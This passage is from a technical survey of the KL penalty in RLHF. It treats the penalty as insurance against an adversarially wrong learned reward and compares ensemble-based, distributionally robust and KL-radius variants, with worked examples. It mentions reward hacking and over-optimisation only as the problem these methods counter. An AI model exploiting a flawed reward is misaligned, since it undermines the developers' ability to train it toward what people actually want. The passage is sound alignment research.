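Raising β enlarges the permitted set because, by Jensen's inequality, an error that meets the condition at one β also meets it at any higher one. As β approaches zero, the adversary can only make responses better than r̂ suggests, which does no harm. As β grows without limit, the condition approaches E_ref[Δ] ≤ 0. The adversary can then use any error that does not overrate the reference policy's responses on average, and the only safe policy is π_ref. Brekelmans and colleagues plot the set for two actions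 with rewards of 1.1 and 0.8. Its boundary is nearly a straight line when the penalty is strong and close to a right angle when it is weak.

So a large β means a strong adversary, while a large θ means a weak one, because θ penalizes the adversary for distortion. β instead penalizes the developer for moving the policy, and increasing that penalty has the same effect as giving her imagined adversary more freedom. Anyone carrying a calibrated θ over to reward learning has to allow for this reversal.

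Allowing larger errors on rarer responses makes sense if the comparisons came from the reference policy, because the reward model was then trained on few examples of the rare ones. But the condition doesn't depend on the comparisons, so the permitted set is the same whether there are a hundred labels or sixty thousand, and whether or not the reward model has a known bias towards long summaries. A developer can account for such evidence only by changing β, which makes the whole set larger or smaller and can't add caution about long summaries specifically.

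### Why the worst reward is flat

Equality in the derivation required π_Δ = π, so the most damaging error for a given policy is

Δ = β log(π/π_ref).

The adversary lowers the reward of responses that training has made more common and raises the reward of those it has made rarer. Ordinary training software already computes the resulting reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual implementation, in which the software adds the reward model's score at the end of the response and subtracts, at each token, β times the difference between the token's log-probabilities under the policy and the reference policy. Summing these terms over the response gives r̂ − β log(π/π_ref), the reward left after the adversary's worst edit.

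At the optimum, log(π*/π_ref) = r̂/β − log Z, where Z is again E_ref[exp(r̂/β)]. The worst error is therefore r̂ − β log Z, and subtracting it from r̂ leaves β log Z for every response.

| β = 1 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Learned reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Optimal policy | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Worst-case error Δ | −1.03 | −0.03 | 0.97 |
| Remaining reward | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.03 |

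To see why the adversary flattens the reward, let m be the highest reward remaining on any response. Then for any permitted error Δ, r̂ ≤ m + Δ everywhere, so Z ≤ exp(m/β) E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ exp(m/β), and m is at least β log Z, which is 1.03 here. Only the error that flattens the reward brings m down to 1.03. If the adversary left any response with a higher reward, a developer who knew about it could switch to it and do better.

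Once the reward is the same for every response, the developer gains nothing by changing her policy, and if she plays π*, the adversary gains nothing by changing the reward. This is a Nash equilibrium, and it explains why the cautious policy spreads its probability over several responses. If the policy always answered C, the adversary would have reason to focus on lowering the reward for C.

With β = 2, the adversary subtracts 1.14 from C's reward, leaving every response with a reward of 0.86. With β = 0.5, it subtracts only 0.69, leaving every response with 1.31. Both feared rewards contradict everything the reward model has learned about which response is better. If either were correct, people would be equally likely to prefer either response in any comparison, which comparison data can test.

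### From costs to sets

Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, gave the first version of this argument. They started with a decision-maker who maximises expected utility minus a KL penalty, and mentioned Hansen and Sargent's robust control as one of several routes to that objective. They then rewrote the KL penalty as an imaginary adversary who subtracts an amount from each option's payoff and incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with those amounts. The flatness result is also theirs. They analysed a single choice, and treated a sequence of decisions as one choice of a complete plan.

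Economists soon arrived at a similar idea while studying why people choose differently when offered the same menu twice. In *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015) model a person who maximises expected utility minus a convex cost of her choice probabilities. An entropy cost gives the logit rule, in which the ratio between two options' probabilities stays the same whatever else is on the menu. They show that the same behaviour can come from a person who is unsure of her true utility and randomises to guard against a malevolent Nature, which makes her preferences a form of variational preferences. This is the closest link between the KL penalty and the economics of misspecification, but she doubts her own utility, whereas Hansen and Sargent's decision-maker doubts a model of the world.

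Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, extended the duality to sequences of decisions and to any convex penalty. They stress that the penalised policy is also optimal for the worst-case reward. With a KL penalty this means little, because the worst-case reward in a single decision is flat, and every policy is optimal for a flat reward. In a sequential problem, a function V assigns each state a value, and the worst-case reward at a state s is V(s) minus the discounted expected V of the next state. Along any path these terms cancel, leaving only the value of the starting state, so all policies tie again. The protection comes from the guarantee about permitted errors.

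Training with an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for acting unpredictably, is closely related to KL-penalised training. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that the bonus also protects against a set of altered rewards. They also trained a simulated robot to push a puck to a goal, then put an obstacle in the way. The policy trained with the bonus had learned many routes and often got round the obstacle, while the policy trained without it had learned only one and almost always hit the obstacle.

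Their analysis implied, oddly, that the original reward was not in the protected set and that a larger entropy bonus could make a policy less robust. Brekelmans and colleagues traced both results to the missing reference policy. Without one, a reward is protected only if exp(Δ/β), summed over the responses, is at most 1. When there is no error, Δ is 0 for every response, so three responses give a sum of 3. Averaging over a reference policy instead gives 1. An entropy bonus and a KL penalty towards a uniform policy lead to the same optimal policy, but their objectives differ by a constant, and the guarantee depends on that constant.

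In *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) worked in the opposite direction, starting with a set of feared errors and deriving the penalty that guards against them. For instance, if the adversary can alter the rewards by a vector of length at most α, the penalty is α times the length of the vector of choice probabilities. This is closer to what a developer with information about reward errors would want to do. It can also save a lot of computing. On a five-by-five grid with errors in both the rewards and the dynamics, evaluating a policy took 54.8 seconds with an explicit adversary and 0.02 seconds with the equivalent penalty.

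To recover the KL penalty, though, Derman and colleagues had to let the set of feared reward errors depend on the policy. With β = 1, each response's reward could fall by at most log(π/π_ref). This dependence is awkward if the penalty expresses a belief about reward errors, since a developer's doubts about r̂ shouldn't change because she has changed her policy. The larger set in Brekelmans and colleagues' paper has the same worst case but avoids the problem, because for the KL penalty its condition involves only β and π_ref. It is the union of Derman and colleagues' sets over all policies, since any Δ that meets the condition is at most β log(π_Δ/π_ref).

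Brekelmans and colleagues also illustrate the adversary in a small grid world, where an agent earns 5 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for stepping in water. When the agent is next to the goal, the adversary cuts the reward for stepping into the goal and raises the reward for stepping towards the water. Policies trained with a stronger penalty can withstand larger cuts, but their guaranteed value is lower.

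### Other reasons for the same formula

The duality shows that a KL-penalised developer acts as if she feared a wrong reward, but not that this fear is why she uses the penalty. Recent accounts of RLHF often give that reason, however, among them *Deep Reinforcement Learning* and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

Ziegler and colleagues intended the KL penalty from the beginning both as a caution and as a way to preserve variety. In their experiments on continuing a text in a given style, the penalty also helped define the task. They deliberately asked people to judge only the style and relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic, so a high β partly made up for what the reward left out.

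Korbak and colleagues, whose main concern is variety, support their Bayesian reading with two observations. Language models degenerate when trained to maximise reward without staying close to a target distribution, while a method that fits the model to a target distribution without maximising any reward performs about as well as KL-penalised training. They conclude that closeness to the target explains the success of RLHF. The reading also separates the choice of target from the method of reaching it, so a developer could sample from π* when using the model instead of training towards it. The reading is still in use. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which simulates reinforcement learning for models whose weights are inaccessible, includes a proof that the Bayesian posterior and the optimal policy are the same.

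Korbak and colleagues concede that their view doesn't yet explain why, in experiments by Yuntao Bai and others, the expected reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. The formula for π* partly explains this relationship. If r̂ has a normal distribution under π_ref with standard deviation σ, the optimal policy raises its mean by σ√(2 KL), the same amount by which an adversary limited to that KL divergence could lower it. But the fearful and Bayesian readings share that formula, so the relationship isn't evidence for one over the other.

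Ortega and Braun instead treat the KL term as the effort of thinking. Their example is a saver who reads up on investments but can't go on searching forever. She starts with a default policy, and each nat by which she improves on it takes effort, much as it takes work to compress a gas into a smaller volume. Ortega and Lee add that she needn't calculate this effort. She may run out of resources, and her behaviour would look to an observer like a deliberate trade-off. This account fairly describes a training run that stops early, but it explains the penalty poorly, because developers subtract the penalty on purpose.

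Another motive for the KL penalty is the trust region, a limit on how far a policy may move so that the estimates guiding it stay reliable. Tang and colleagues give stability and limited distribution shift as the usual motives for the KL term, and cite the trust-region work of John Schulman and others. That work limits each update relative to the current policy, whereas the RLHF penalty normally measures distance from the same starting model throughout training. Developers can use one without the other. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites successful training of reasoning models with proximal policy optimisation, which restrains each update, but with no KL penalty.

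Those reasoning models were trained with rule-based rewards, which leave less room for the errors of a learned reward model. If developers drop the KL penalty when they trust the reward, that is some evidence that they used it partly out of fear of a wrong reward. The evidence is not conclusive, because there may be other reasons to drop the penalty. Variety may matter less when a problem has one correct answer, and a model learning to reason may need to change a lot from its starting policy.

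The same paper calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge", because it limits the damage the learned reward can do but doesn't fix the reward, and argues for correcting the reward directly. The duality weakens this objection a little, since the penalty is equivalent to a pessimistic correction of r̂. But this correction depends only on how far each response's probability has moved, not on where the reward model is likely to be wrong, so there is still a case for a better-informed correction.

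A single β can also reflect more than one motive. Suppose a developer uses 0.1 and would want 0.04 of it for variety even if the reward were perfect. The duality then applies to the remaining 0.06, and the penalty insures against overrating a one-in-a-hundred kind of response by 0.28 standard deviations instead of 0.46. The trained policy doesn't reveal this split, just as bets on an unknown urn can't separate fear from risk aversion. The split would show in how she responded to a better reward model, because she should reduce the 0.06 as her doubts about r̂ shrank but keep the 0.04.

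## What if the fear is placed on the reward estimate itself?

To apply a correction where the reward model is likely to be wrong, developers need some measure of its uncertainty. They often get one by training several reward models, called an ensemble, and checking how much their scores differ. Suppose eight of ten models give a response a score of 1 and the other two give it −1. The mean is 0.6, the same as if all ten had given 0.6, but a cautious developer would trust the unanimous score more.

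Multiplier preferences can express that caution directly. Treat the response's reward R as uncertain, with the ten scores as its approximating model, and let the adversary reweight the scores at θ per nat. The response is then worth

−θ log E[exp(−R/θ)].

At θ = 1, the average of exp(−R) is 0.8e⁻¹ + 0.2e = 0.84, so the response's value is 0.18. The adversary produces this value by raising the combined weight of the two low scores from 20% to 65%. The developer replaces r̂ with such values and trains as before, usually keeping the KL penalty. As in the economics, a small θ means a lot of fear.

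### An optimistic twin

In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) ask what single number should replace an uncertain reward in KL-penalised training. They derive both this formula and its mirror image, and find that the Bayesian and fearful readings give opposite answers.

On the Bayesian side, imagine a judge who approves a response of reward r with probability exp(r/β), after shifting rewards so that the highest possible one is 0. Take π_ref as the prior and condition on approval. If the reward is uncertain, the chance of approval is E[exp(R/β)], and the posterior is π_ref multiplied by that average. KL-penalised training would produce the same policy from a reward of

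β log E[exp(R/β)].

This is never below the mean, by Jensen's inequality. For the ten scores it is 0.81 at β = 1 and 0.98 at β = 0.1, so disagreement among them makes the response more attractive, whereas a developer worried about over-optimisation wants disagreement to make it less attractive.

The Bayesian and fearful readings give the same policy when the reward is a known number, but different policies when it is uncertain. The Bayesian reading's optimism comes from assuming that approval rises exponentially with reward, not from Bayes' rule alone. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proves that a policy's expected reward depends only on each response's mean reward, so an ordinary expected-utility maximiser would use the mean, 0.6.

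### Mean, minimum and variance

Expanding the pessimistic value in powers of 1/θ gives

μ − σ²/(2θ) + κ₃/(6θ²) − κ₄/(24θ³) + …,

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of R, κ₃ is its third central moment, and κ₄ is its fourth central moment minus 3σ⁴. In the optimistic expansion every sign is a plus. If R has a normal distribution, everything after the variance vanishes, which leaves the formula μ − σ²/(2θ) from the economic examples.

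Thomas Coste and colleagues had proposed three ways to combine an ensemble's scores: take the mean, take the minimum, or subtract λ times the variance from the mean. Hahami and colleagues show that all three come from the pessimistic value, which approaches the mean as θ grows and the minimum as θ shrinks to zero. Cutting off the expansion after the variance term gives the third rule, with λ = 1/(2θ).

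For the ensemble of ten, the variance is 0.64, and the results are as follows.

| θ | Weight on the two low scores | Exact value | Mean minus σ²/(2θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | −0.68 | −1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | −0.84 | −2.60 |
| near 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | no lower limit |

The variance formula can give a value that is too high or too low. At θ = 1 it is too high because the formula leaves out the skew caused by the two dissenting models, whose scores are far below the rest. The third term alone would subtract another 0.13. At θ = 0.1 the formula gives −2.6, which is too low, because no model scored the response below −1 and an adversary who can only reweight the ten scores can't bring the value below the lowest of them.

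Hahami and colleagues plot an ensemble with the same eight-to-two split and point out this excess, but they still recommend the variance formula as the default for small ensembles. This is because with five members, the estimated variance already has a relative error of about 71%, and the errors in the higher moments are worse. The exact formula also gives too high a value on average in small samples, and a few members may miss the low tail altogether. The recommendation is reasonable when θ is large compared with the spread of the scores. In this example, the variance formula drops below the lowest score once θ is under 0.2, and Ziegler and colleagues used policy penalties of 0.03 and 0.1.

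### Should θ equal β?

Those penalties matter because Hahami and colleagues set θ equal to β. They say the two parameters have distinct roles and need not be equal, but they equate them for simplicity and count it as an advantage that the developer no longer has to tune λ. Because both parameters are in units of reward per nat, setting them equal still works when the reward is rescaled, whereas a fixed λ does not.

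In the optimistic derivation there is only one β, so the question doesn't arise. In the pessimistic one, nothing connects what the adversary pays to distort a response's reward with what the developer pays to move the policy. With a normal distribution and two separate parameters, the optimal policy is proportional to

π_ref exp[(μ − σ²/(2θ))/β].

Tying θ to β has the opposite effect from the one a cautious developer wants. If she distrusts r̂ and raises β from 0.03 to 0.1, she also raises θ, which cuts the deduction for variance by 70%. Suppose the disputed response competes with one that all ten models score at 0.5. At θ = β = 1 the disputed response is worth 0.18 and loses. At θ = β = 10 it is worth 0.57 and wins, so raising the policy penalty has made her favour the response her models disagree about. The harm is limited because the policy hardly moves at β = 10.

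A developer who raises β only to keep outputs varied would unintentionally lower her pessimism in the same way. Setting θ equal to β also makes the penalty severe when β is small. With θ = β = 0.03, a standard deviation of 0.25 among the scores lowers a response's reward by 1.04 units. Hahami and colleagues also allow θ = cβ, where c expresses the desired pessimism, but then someone has to choose c.

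### Ten models or ten people?

The ten scores could also be ratings from ten people. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the pessimistic value to such ratings after training. The language model writes several candidate answers, and the method picks the one with the highest pessimistic value. A developer can also cap the deduction from the mean, or pick the least disputed answer among those within a small margin of the best. Adding a constant to every rating doesn't change the deduction, which is useful because comparisons don't determine that constant.

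They also derive a second deduction, from sampling error. If n people rate each of K candidates, then with probability 1 − α every candidate's true mean is at least

μ̂ − cσ̂√(log(K/α)/n),

less a smaller term, where μ̂ and σ̂ are the sample mean and standard deviation and c is a constant. Up to that smaller term, this is the lowest mean an adversary could reach within a limited chi-squared divergence of the observed ratings, with a limit proportional to 1/n.

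More data shrinks only one of the two deductions. Collecting a hundred times as many ratings cuts the allowance for sampling error to a tenth. But if 80% of a large population rate a response at 1 and 20% rate it at −1, the pessimistic value at θ = 1 stays 0.42 below the mean however many people the developer asks. If the true reward is the average over people, it is 0.6, and there is no error left to fear. The 0.42 deduction then only penalizes controversy. A developer may have good reasons to do that, but those reasons are not evidence that r̂ is wrong.

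When several reward models score an answer, Zou and colleagues apply the formula twice, first to each model's scores and then across the models, with a different parameter each time. This resembles Hansen and Sargent's advice to keep separate penalties for doubts within a model and doubts about which model to use.

### Making movement cost more where scores vary

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, limit how far the policy moves according to how uncertain the reward estimates are. They trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models' scores varied widely even for a correct answer about who created Superman. They treat each learned reward as the true reward plus normal noise with variance σ²(x, y), independent across responses. The noise in a policy's estimated gain over the reference policy π_ref then has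 variance Σ(π − π_ref)²σ². Limiting this variance makes the policy move less on responses with noisy scores. They prove that, with suitably matched limits, the resulting policy is no more likely to underperform π_ref than a policy whose limit ignores the noise variance.

They also give a version closer to the usual penalty, which limits the expected value of σ² log(π/π_ref). They state its solution as π_ref exp(r̂/(βσ²)), normalised, but this can't be right when the variances differ. Take two responses that are equally likely under π_ref, both with a learned reward of 1, with variances of 1 and 4. At β = 1 the stated formula gives the steadier response a probability of 0.68. Subtract 2 from both rewards, which changes nothing about the problem, and it gives 0.32. Solving the problem with a multiplier for the condition that probabilities sum to one gives

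π ∝ π_ref exp((r̂ − ν)/(βσ²)),

where ν is the same for every response to the prompt and has to satisfy that condition. The steadier response then gets 0.74 in both cases. A developer who used the stated formula would let an arbitrary constant decide whether she favoured certainty or doubt.

### One adversary for each response, or one for all?

The ensemble rules let the adversary choose the worst score for each response separately, so the scores can come from different models even if those models couldn't both be right. Suppose one reward model gives B a 2 and C a 0, a second gives B a 0 and C a 2, and both give the reference policy's usual answer 0.8. Taking the minimum for each response leaves B and C at 0, so the policy stays where it is. If the adversary had to choose one model for all responses, the policy could do better by answering B half the time and C half the time, which averages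 1 under either model.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, build such an adversary without an ensemble. A reward model usually turns a response into a list of numbers, e, and then takes a weighted sum, so the adversary can alter the weights for all responses at once. Let M be the sum of the products eeᵀ over the responses in the preference data, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. The adversary may move the weights by a vector v as long as √(vᵀMv) ≤ b. Write g for the average e under the policy minus the average e over a set of reference responses. The worst case then lowers the policy's estimated gain by

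b√(gᵀM⁻¹g).

This deduction is larger in directions that the training data cover less well, a difference that the plain KL penalty doesn't take into account. Zhang and colleagues prove that it is less conservative than deducting for each response separately. The basic reason is that the length of an average of vectors is at most their average length, so errors that push different responses in different directions partly cancel. However, the method takes the numbers in e as given and treats only the final weights as uncertain.

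Subtracting the reference responses does a separate job. Consider three reward models that score a reference answer A and a new answer B.

| Reward model | A | B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.7 |

An adversary who minimises the policy's reward always picks model 2, which simply scores every answer low. The developer then moves to B without considering model 3, the only model that ranks A higher. An adversary who minimises the gain over A picks model 3, and the developer stays with A. Subtracting A's reward cancels any error shared by both answers, such as a constant offset, so the adversary has to use an error that affects them differently.

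Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, use this relative measure with a set of candidate reward models. For a single reward r with optimal policy π_r, the best achievable gain over the reference policy, after the KL penalty, is

β log E_ref[exp(r/β)] − E_ref[r] = β KL(π_ref‖π_r).

They conclude that if the set of candidates contains every weighted average of its members, the cautious developer should pick whichever of the candidates' optimal policies is closest to π_ref. If the set contains only the two models that disagree about B and C, the even split is better than either model's optimal policy. They also warn that a small set may include no good approximation to r*, while a very rich set keeps the policy very close to π_ref, because at least one member will penalise any given change.

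The data can also set a price for each reward function. In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024), the adversary may choose any reward function in a class but pays for fitting the comparisons badly. Leaving aside the policy's own KL penalty, the inner problem amounts to

min over r of { E_π[r] − E_base[r] + θL(r) },

where E_base is the average under a baseline policy and L is the loss from fitting the Bradley–Terry model, in nats. If B beat A in 73 of 100 comparisons, the fitted gap is about 1, and erasing it would raise the summed loss by about 11 nats. The flat worst-case reward behind the KL penalty would therefore be very expensive for this adversary.

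Even with a joint adversary, maximising worst-case reward can discard the reward model's ranking. Suppose two responses have learned rewards of 1 and 0, and the adversary may change the rewards by a total of 2. The policy with the best worst-case reward then splits its probability evenly between them. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* instead minimises worst-case regret, where regret is how far a policy's reward falls short of the best policy's under the true reward. In this example, the resulting policy gives the higher-ranked response a probability of 0.75 and the other 0.25, with a worst-case regret of 0.75. As the adversary's allowance grows, this policy also approaches an even split, but more slowly.

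### Doubting the comparisons

The fear can also be placed on the comparisons themselves. Most work of this kind starts from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model. The formula for π* implies that the reward equals β log(π*/π_ref) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. A developer can therefore replace r̂ with β log(π/π_ref) in the Bradley–Terry formula and fit the policy directly to the comparisons. The loss on each comparison is the negative log of the probability that the formula gives to the judge's choice.

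*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) lets an adversary shift the distribution of comparisons and trains the policy to minimise the worst average loss. With a KL limit, the adversary's weights are proportional to exp(loss/τ), where τ plays the same role as θ. If eight comparisons in ten have a loss of 0.2 and two have a loss of 2.2, at τ = 1 the weight on those two rises from 20% to 65%, as it did for the two low scores. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) uses the same weights for a method that fits differences in reward. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the approach to robust control, with preference data in place of the laws that govern how a system moves.

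Xu and colleagues want to protect users whose preferences differ from the labellers'. Even a small change in the mix of judges can change which response wins. In the earlier example, 70% of judges preferred A by one unit and 30% preferred B by five, and A narrowly won. Raising the minority's share to 33% reverses the result, and the divergence between the two mixes is only 0.002 nats. If the developer knows which group each judge belongs to, the adversary can reweight the groups directly. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, train for the group with the highest loss, which is the max-min rule over mixtures of groups. They concede that this may be too conservative and lower average performance.

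In other versions, the adversary can change only the labels. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), it can move an estimated preference probability q by at most √(ρq(1 − q)), where ρ is the limit on the chi-squared divergence. With ρ = 0.04, a probability of 0.80 can fall to 0.72. *TPO* (2026) combines label shifts with shifts in the prompts and group weights.

With this protection, the error bound that Xu and colleagues prove for a simple class of policies shrinks more slowly as data is added. It scales as n^(−1/4) for n comparisons, compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO, so halving it takes sixteen times the data instead of four. They leave open whether a better bound exists. Reweighting by loss also can't distinguish a neglected minority from a careless labeller, since both produce comparisons that the policy fits badly. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*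 (2024), an earlier robust version of DPO, addresses noisy comparisons like the careless labeller's.

*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that labels can be systematically wrong, and that the kind of shift a developer allows matters as well as its size. A KL limit only lets the adversary reweight comparisons people have already made. If every labeller rewarded copying, no reweighting would produce a comparison that penalised it.

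### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble has the same blind spot. Suppose all ten reward models give a copied summary a reward of 1 when its true reward is 0. The variance is zero, the minimum is 1, and −θ log E[exp(−R/θ)] is 1 for every θ, so the adversary cannot lower the estimate however fearful the developer is. Models trained on the same comparisons can differ through random initialisation, data order or the sample each one saw, so their disagreement reflects training noise much better than bias in the labels.

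Adding models to an ensemble doesn't help if they all learn the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues found that an ensemble of three small reward models gave poor warnings on Reddit summaries and that using five was no better, probably because models of that size captured the preferences badly. Disagreement can also be a false alarm, as it was for the correct answer about Superman.

Fisch and colleagues deliberately made the members disagree. They relabelled all the comparisons with a separate "oracle" reward model, then trained five reward models on subsets in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of the time, so that the models differed in how much they rewarded length. This gives the adversary a length bias to exploit, but only because the researchers already suspected one.

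The KL penalty doesn't depend on disagreement among the reward models, so it still offers some protection when they are all wrong in the same way, mainly against modest errors on responses that the reference policy rarely gives. A developer who trusts her ensemble's warnings but suspects a shared bias therefore has reason to raise β without changing θ, which she can't do if she has tied the two together.

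## Should one fix the penalty or the KL radius?

A developer who wants more caution can raise β. She can instead set a KL radius δ, the largest divergence from the reference policy that she permits, and maximise the learned reward within it. Both methods give the same policies as long as the learned reward stays the same, but they give different policies when she retrains the reward model, changes the prompts or starts from a different reference policy.

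### Each β has its radius

Let π* be the optimal policy at some β, and let δ be its divergence from π_ref. Since π* is optimal, every other policy π satisfies

E_π[r̂] − β KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ E_π*[r̂] − βδ.

If π also stays within δ nats, its learned reward can't exceed that of π*. So π* also maximizes the learned reward within the radius.

As β rises, the divergence of π* from the reference falls at a rate of Var(r̂)/β³, with the variance taken under π*. Each radius therefore corresponds to one β, up to a limit. In the first three-response example, with reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a radius of 0.30 nats gives the same policy as β = 1, and a radius of 1.06 nats gives the same policy as β = 0.5. A radius above 2.30 nats does not constrain the policy, because even a policy that always answers C is only 2.30 nats from the reference.

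### What happens when the reward is rescaled

Suppose r̂ has a normal distribution under π_ref with standard deviation σ. The optimal policy raises its mean by σ²/β and leaves its spread alone, so

KL(π*‖π_ref) = σ²/(2β²), and β = σ/√(2δ).

With σ = 1 and β = 0.2, the divergence is 12.5 nats. If every reward doubles, the same β gives 50 nats, and keeping the divergence at 12.5 nats requires β = 0.4.

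| σ | KL at β = 0.2 | Gain in standard deviations | β that gives 12.5 nats | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 5 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 5 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 2 | 50 | 10 | 0.4 | 5 |

These are the optimal policies. Training often stops short of the optimum, so the divergence in a real run may grow less than fourfold.

Whether the policy should move further depends on why the reward scale changed. In the Bradley–Terry model, reward gaps are log-odds. A pair of responses that splits hurried judges 73 to 27 might split careful ones 88 to 12, which raises the gap from 1 to 2. The larger gap reflects better evidence, so the policy can reasonably move further. But gaps can also be large because the reward model has overfitted its comparisons. A fixed β lets the policy move further in both cases, while a fixed radius keeps it within the same KL divergence whatever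 the cause.

A fixed radius also has a weakness, shown in the top row of the table. When a reward model gives responses nearly equal scores, a fixed β leaves the policy almost where it started, but a fixed radius still moves it 12.5 nats away, based on differences that may be mostly noise.

Fixing β and fixing the radius δ also protect against different errors. With β fixed at 0.2, an adversary can overrate a kind of response that occurs one time in a hundred by at most 0.92 units of reward, whatever the spread of r̂. With δ fixed at 12.5 nats, the limit is 0.92 standard deviations of r̂, because β then rises and falls with the standard deviation σ. So a developer should fix β if they can bound the reward's error in log-odds, but has more reason to fix δ if they can bound it only relative to the reward's spread.

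Normalising the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did, removes much of the difference between fixing the penalty and fixing the KL radius. Normalisation mattered in their online runs, where they retrained the reward model 19 times as new labels came in. But the variance they set to 1 includes variance between prompts, and only variance between responses to the same prompt affects the optimal policy. If half the variance is between prompts, β = 0.2 gives an average KL of 6.25 nats instead of 12.5. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't determine how rewards differ between prompts, so part of the normalisation is arbitrary.

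*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies a similar problem with β when the reward is 1 for a valid response and 0 for an invalid one. It calculates that a developer who wants 90% valid responses needs a β of 0.23 if the reference policy is valid 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is valid half the time. If the reference policy is already at 90%, β has to be infinite. The paper recommends choosing the target percentage instead. A fixed radius wouldn't solve this either, because the three cases need radii of 1.76, 0.37 and 0 nats. A developer also can't assume that a radius carries over to a larger model, since *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) found that effective KL budgets vary with model size.

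### Steering β during training

Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β with a feedback controller in only some of their experiments, although RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes β as having begun as one. After each update, the controller computes how far the measured KL is above or below its target, as a fraction of the target, and limits the result to between −0.2 and 0.2. It then multiplies β by 1 plus a tenth of that number. β can therefore change by at most 2% at a time, and doubling it takes about 35 updates. The controller responds to the measured KL, so it works even when the policy is far from its optimum. PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* implements the same method.

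Developers still use such controllers. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) trains Llama 3.2 models with a KL target of 0.03. Its controller multiplies β by 1.5 when the KL exceeds 0.036 and divides it by 1.5 when the KL drops below 0.024, but keeps β between 0.02 and 0.15. Once β reaches 0.15, the controller can't strengthen the penalty any further, so the KL can stay above the target. *Pixelis* (2026) uses a more elaborate controller, which also reacts to the accumulated gap between the KL and its target and to the latest change in that gap. Its target is 0.15 nats per token. A per-token target gives longer responses a larger radius, 15 nats for 100 tokens and 150 for 1,000.

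A controller is hardest to avoid when the reward's scale is unknown. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) takes its reward from how another model's probabilities changed during its training. Apart from a constant, this equals the reward that model was trained on divided by the β used, and neither number can be recovered from the finished model. The paper concludes that no single coefficient can be calibrated in advance, so it adjusts the coefficient during training according to the sign of the average reward, without a target KL.

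Others keep β fixed within a run and compare several values, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* does with a one-billion-parameter model. Higher values kept the policy closer to the reference but let it explore less.

A fixed β limits total movement only if the reference policy also stays fixed. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests resets, which make the current policy the new reference before training continues. In the normal example with β = 0.2, each stage moves the policy 12.5 nats from its latest reference. The policy is 50 nats from the original reference after two stages and 112.5 after three. Keeping the original reference and cutting β to a half and then a third of its initial value gives the same optimal policies. In the experiments, this schedule beat a constant β but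 did worse than resets. The paper attributes this to resets keeping the policy near the good region it found in the previous stage.

### One radius for all prompts, or one for each?

The usual penalty and the usual target both apply to the KL averaged over prompts. Suppose half the prompts have a reward spread of 1 and the other half a spread of 3, and the developer wants an average KL of 12.5 nats. Then β is 0.45 for every prompt, the policy moves 2.5 nats on the first kind and 22.5 on the second, and the average gain in learned reward is 11.2. If she instead limits every prompt to 12.5 nats, she needs a β of 0.2 for the first kind and 0.6 for the second, and the average gain drops to 10.

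The average radius yields more reward because it lets the policy move further on prompts where r̂ predicts larger gains. This helps if those predictions are right. But a prompt may also have a wide spread of predicted rewards because the reward model is extrapolating badly there, and then the policy moves furthest where the reward is least reliable.

Some methods treat each prompt separately. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) chooses a β for each training example by estimating how the policy would behave under slightly different penalties. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* limits the feared reward error for each prompt and drops the KL penalty, but still measures KL to set that limit. It also notes that a real model can't exactly follow a separate solution for each prompt,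 because the same parameters shape all its answers.

### Agreement at one point

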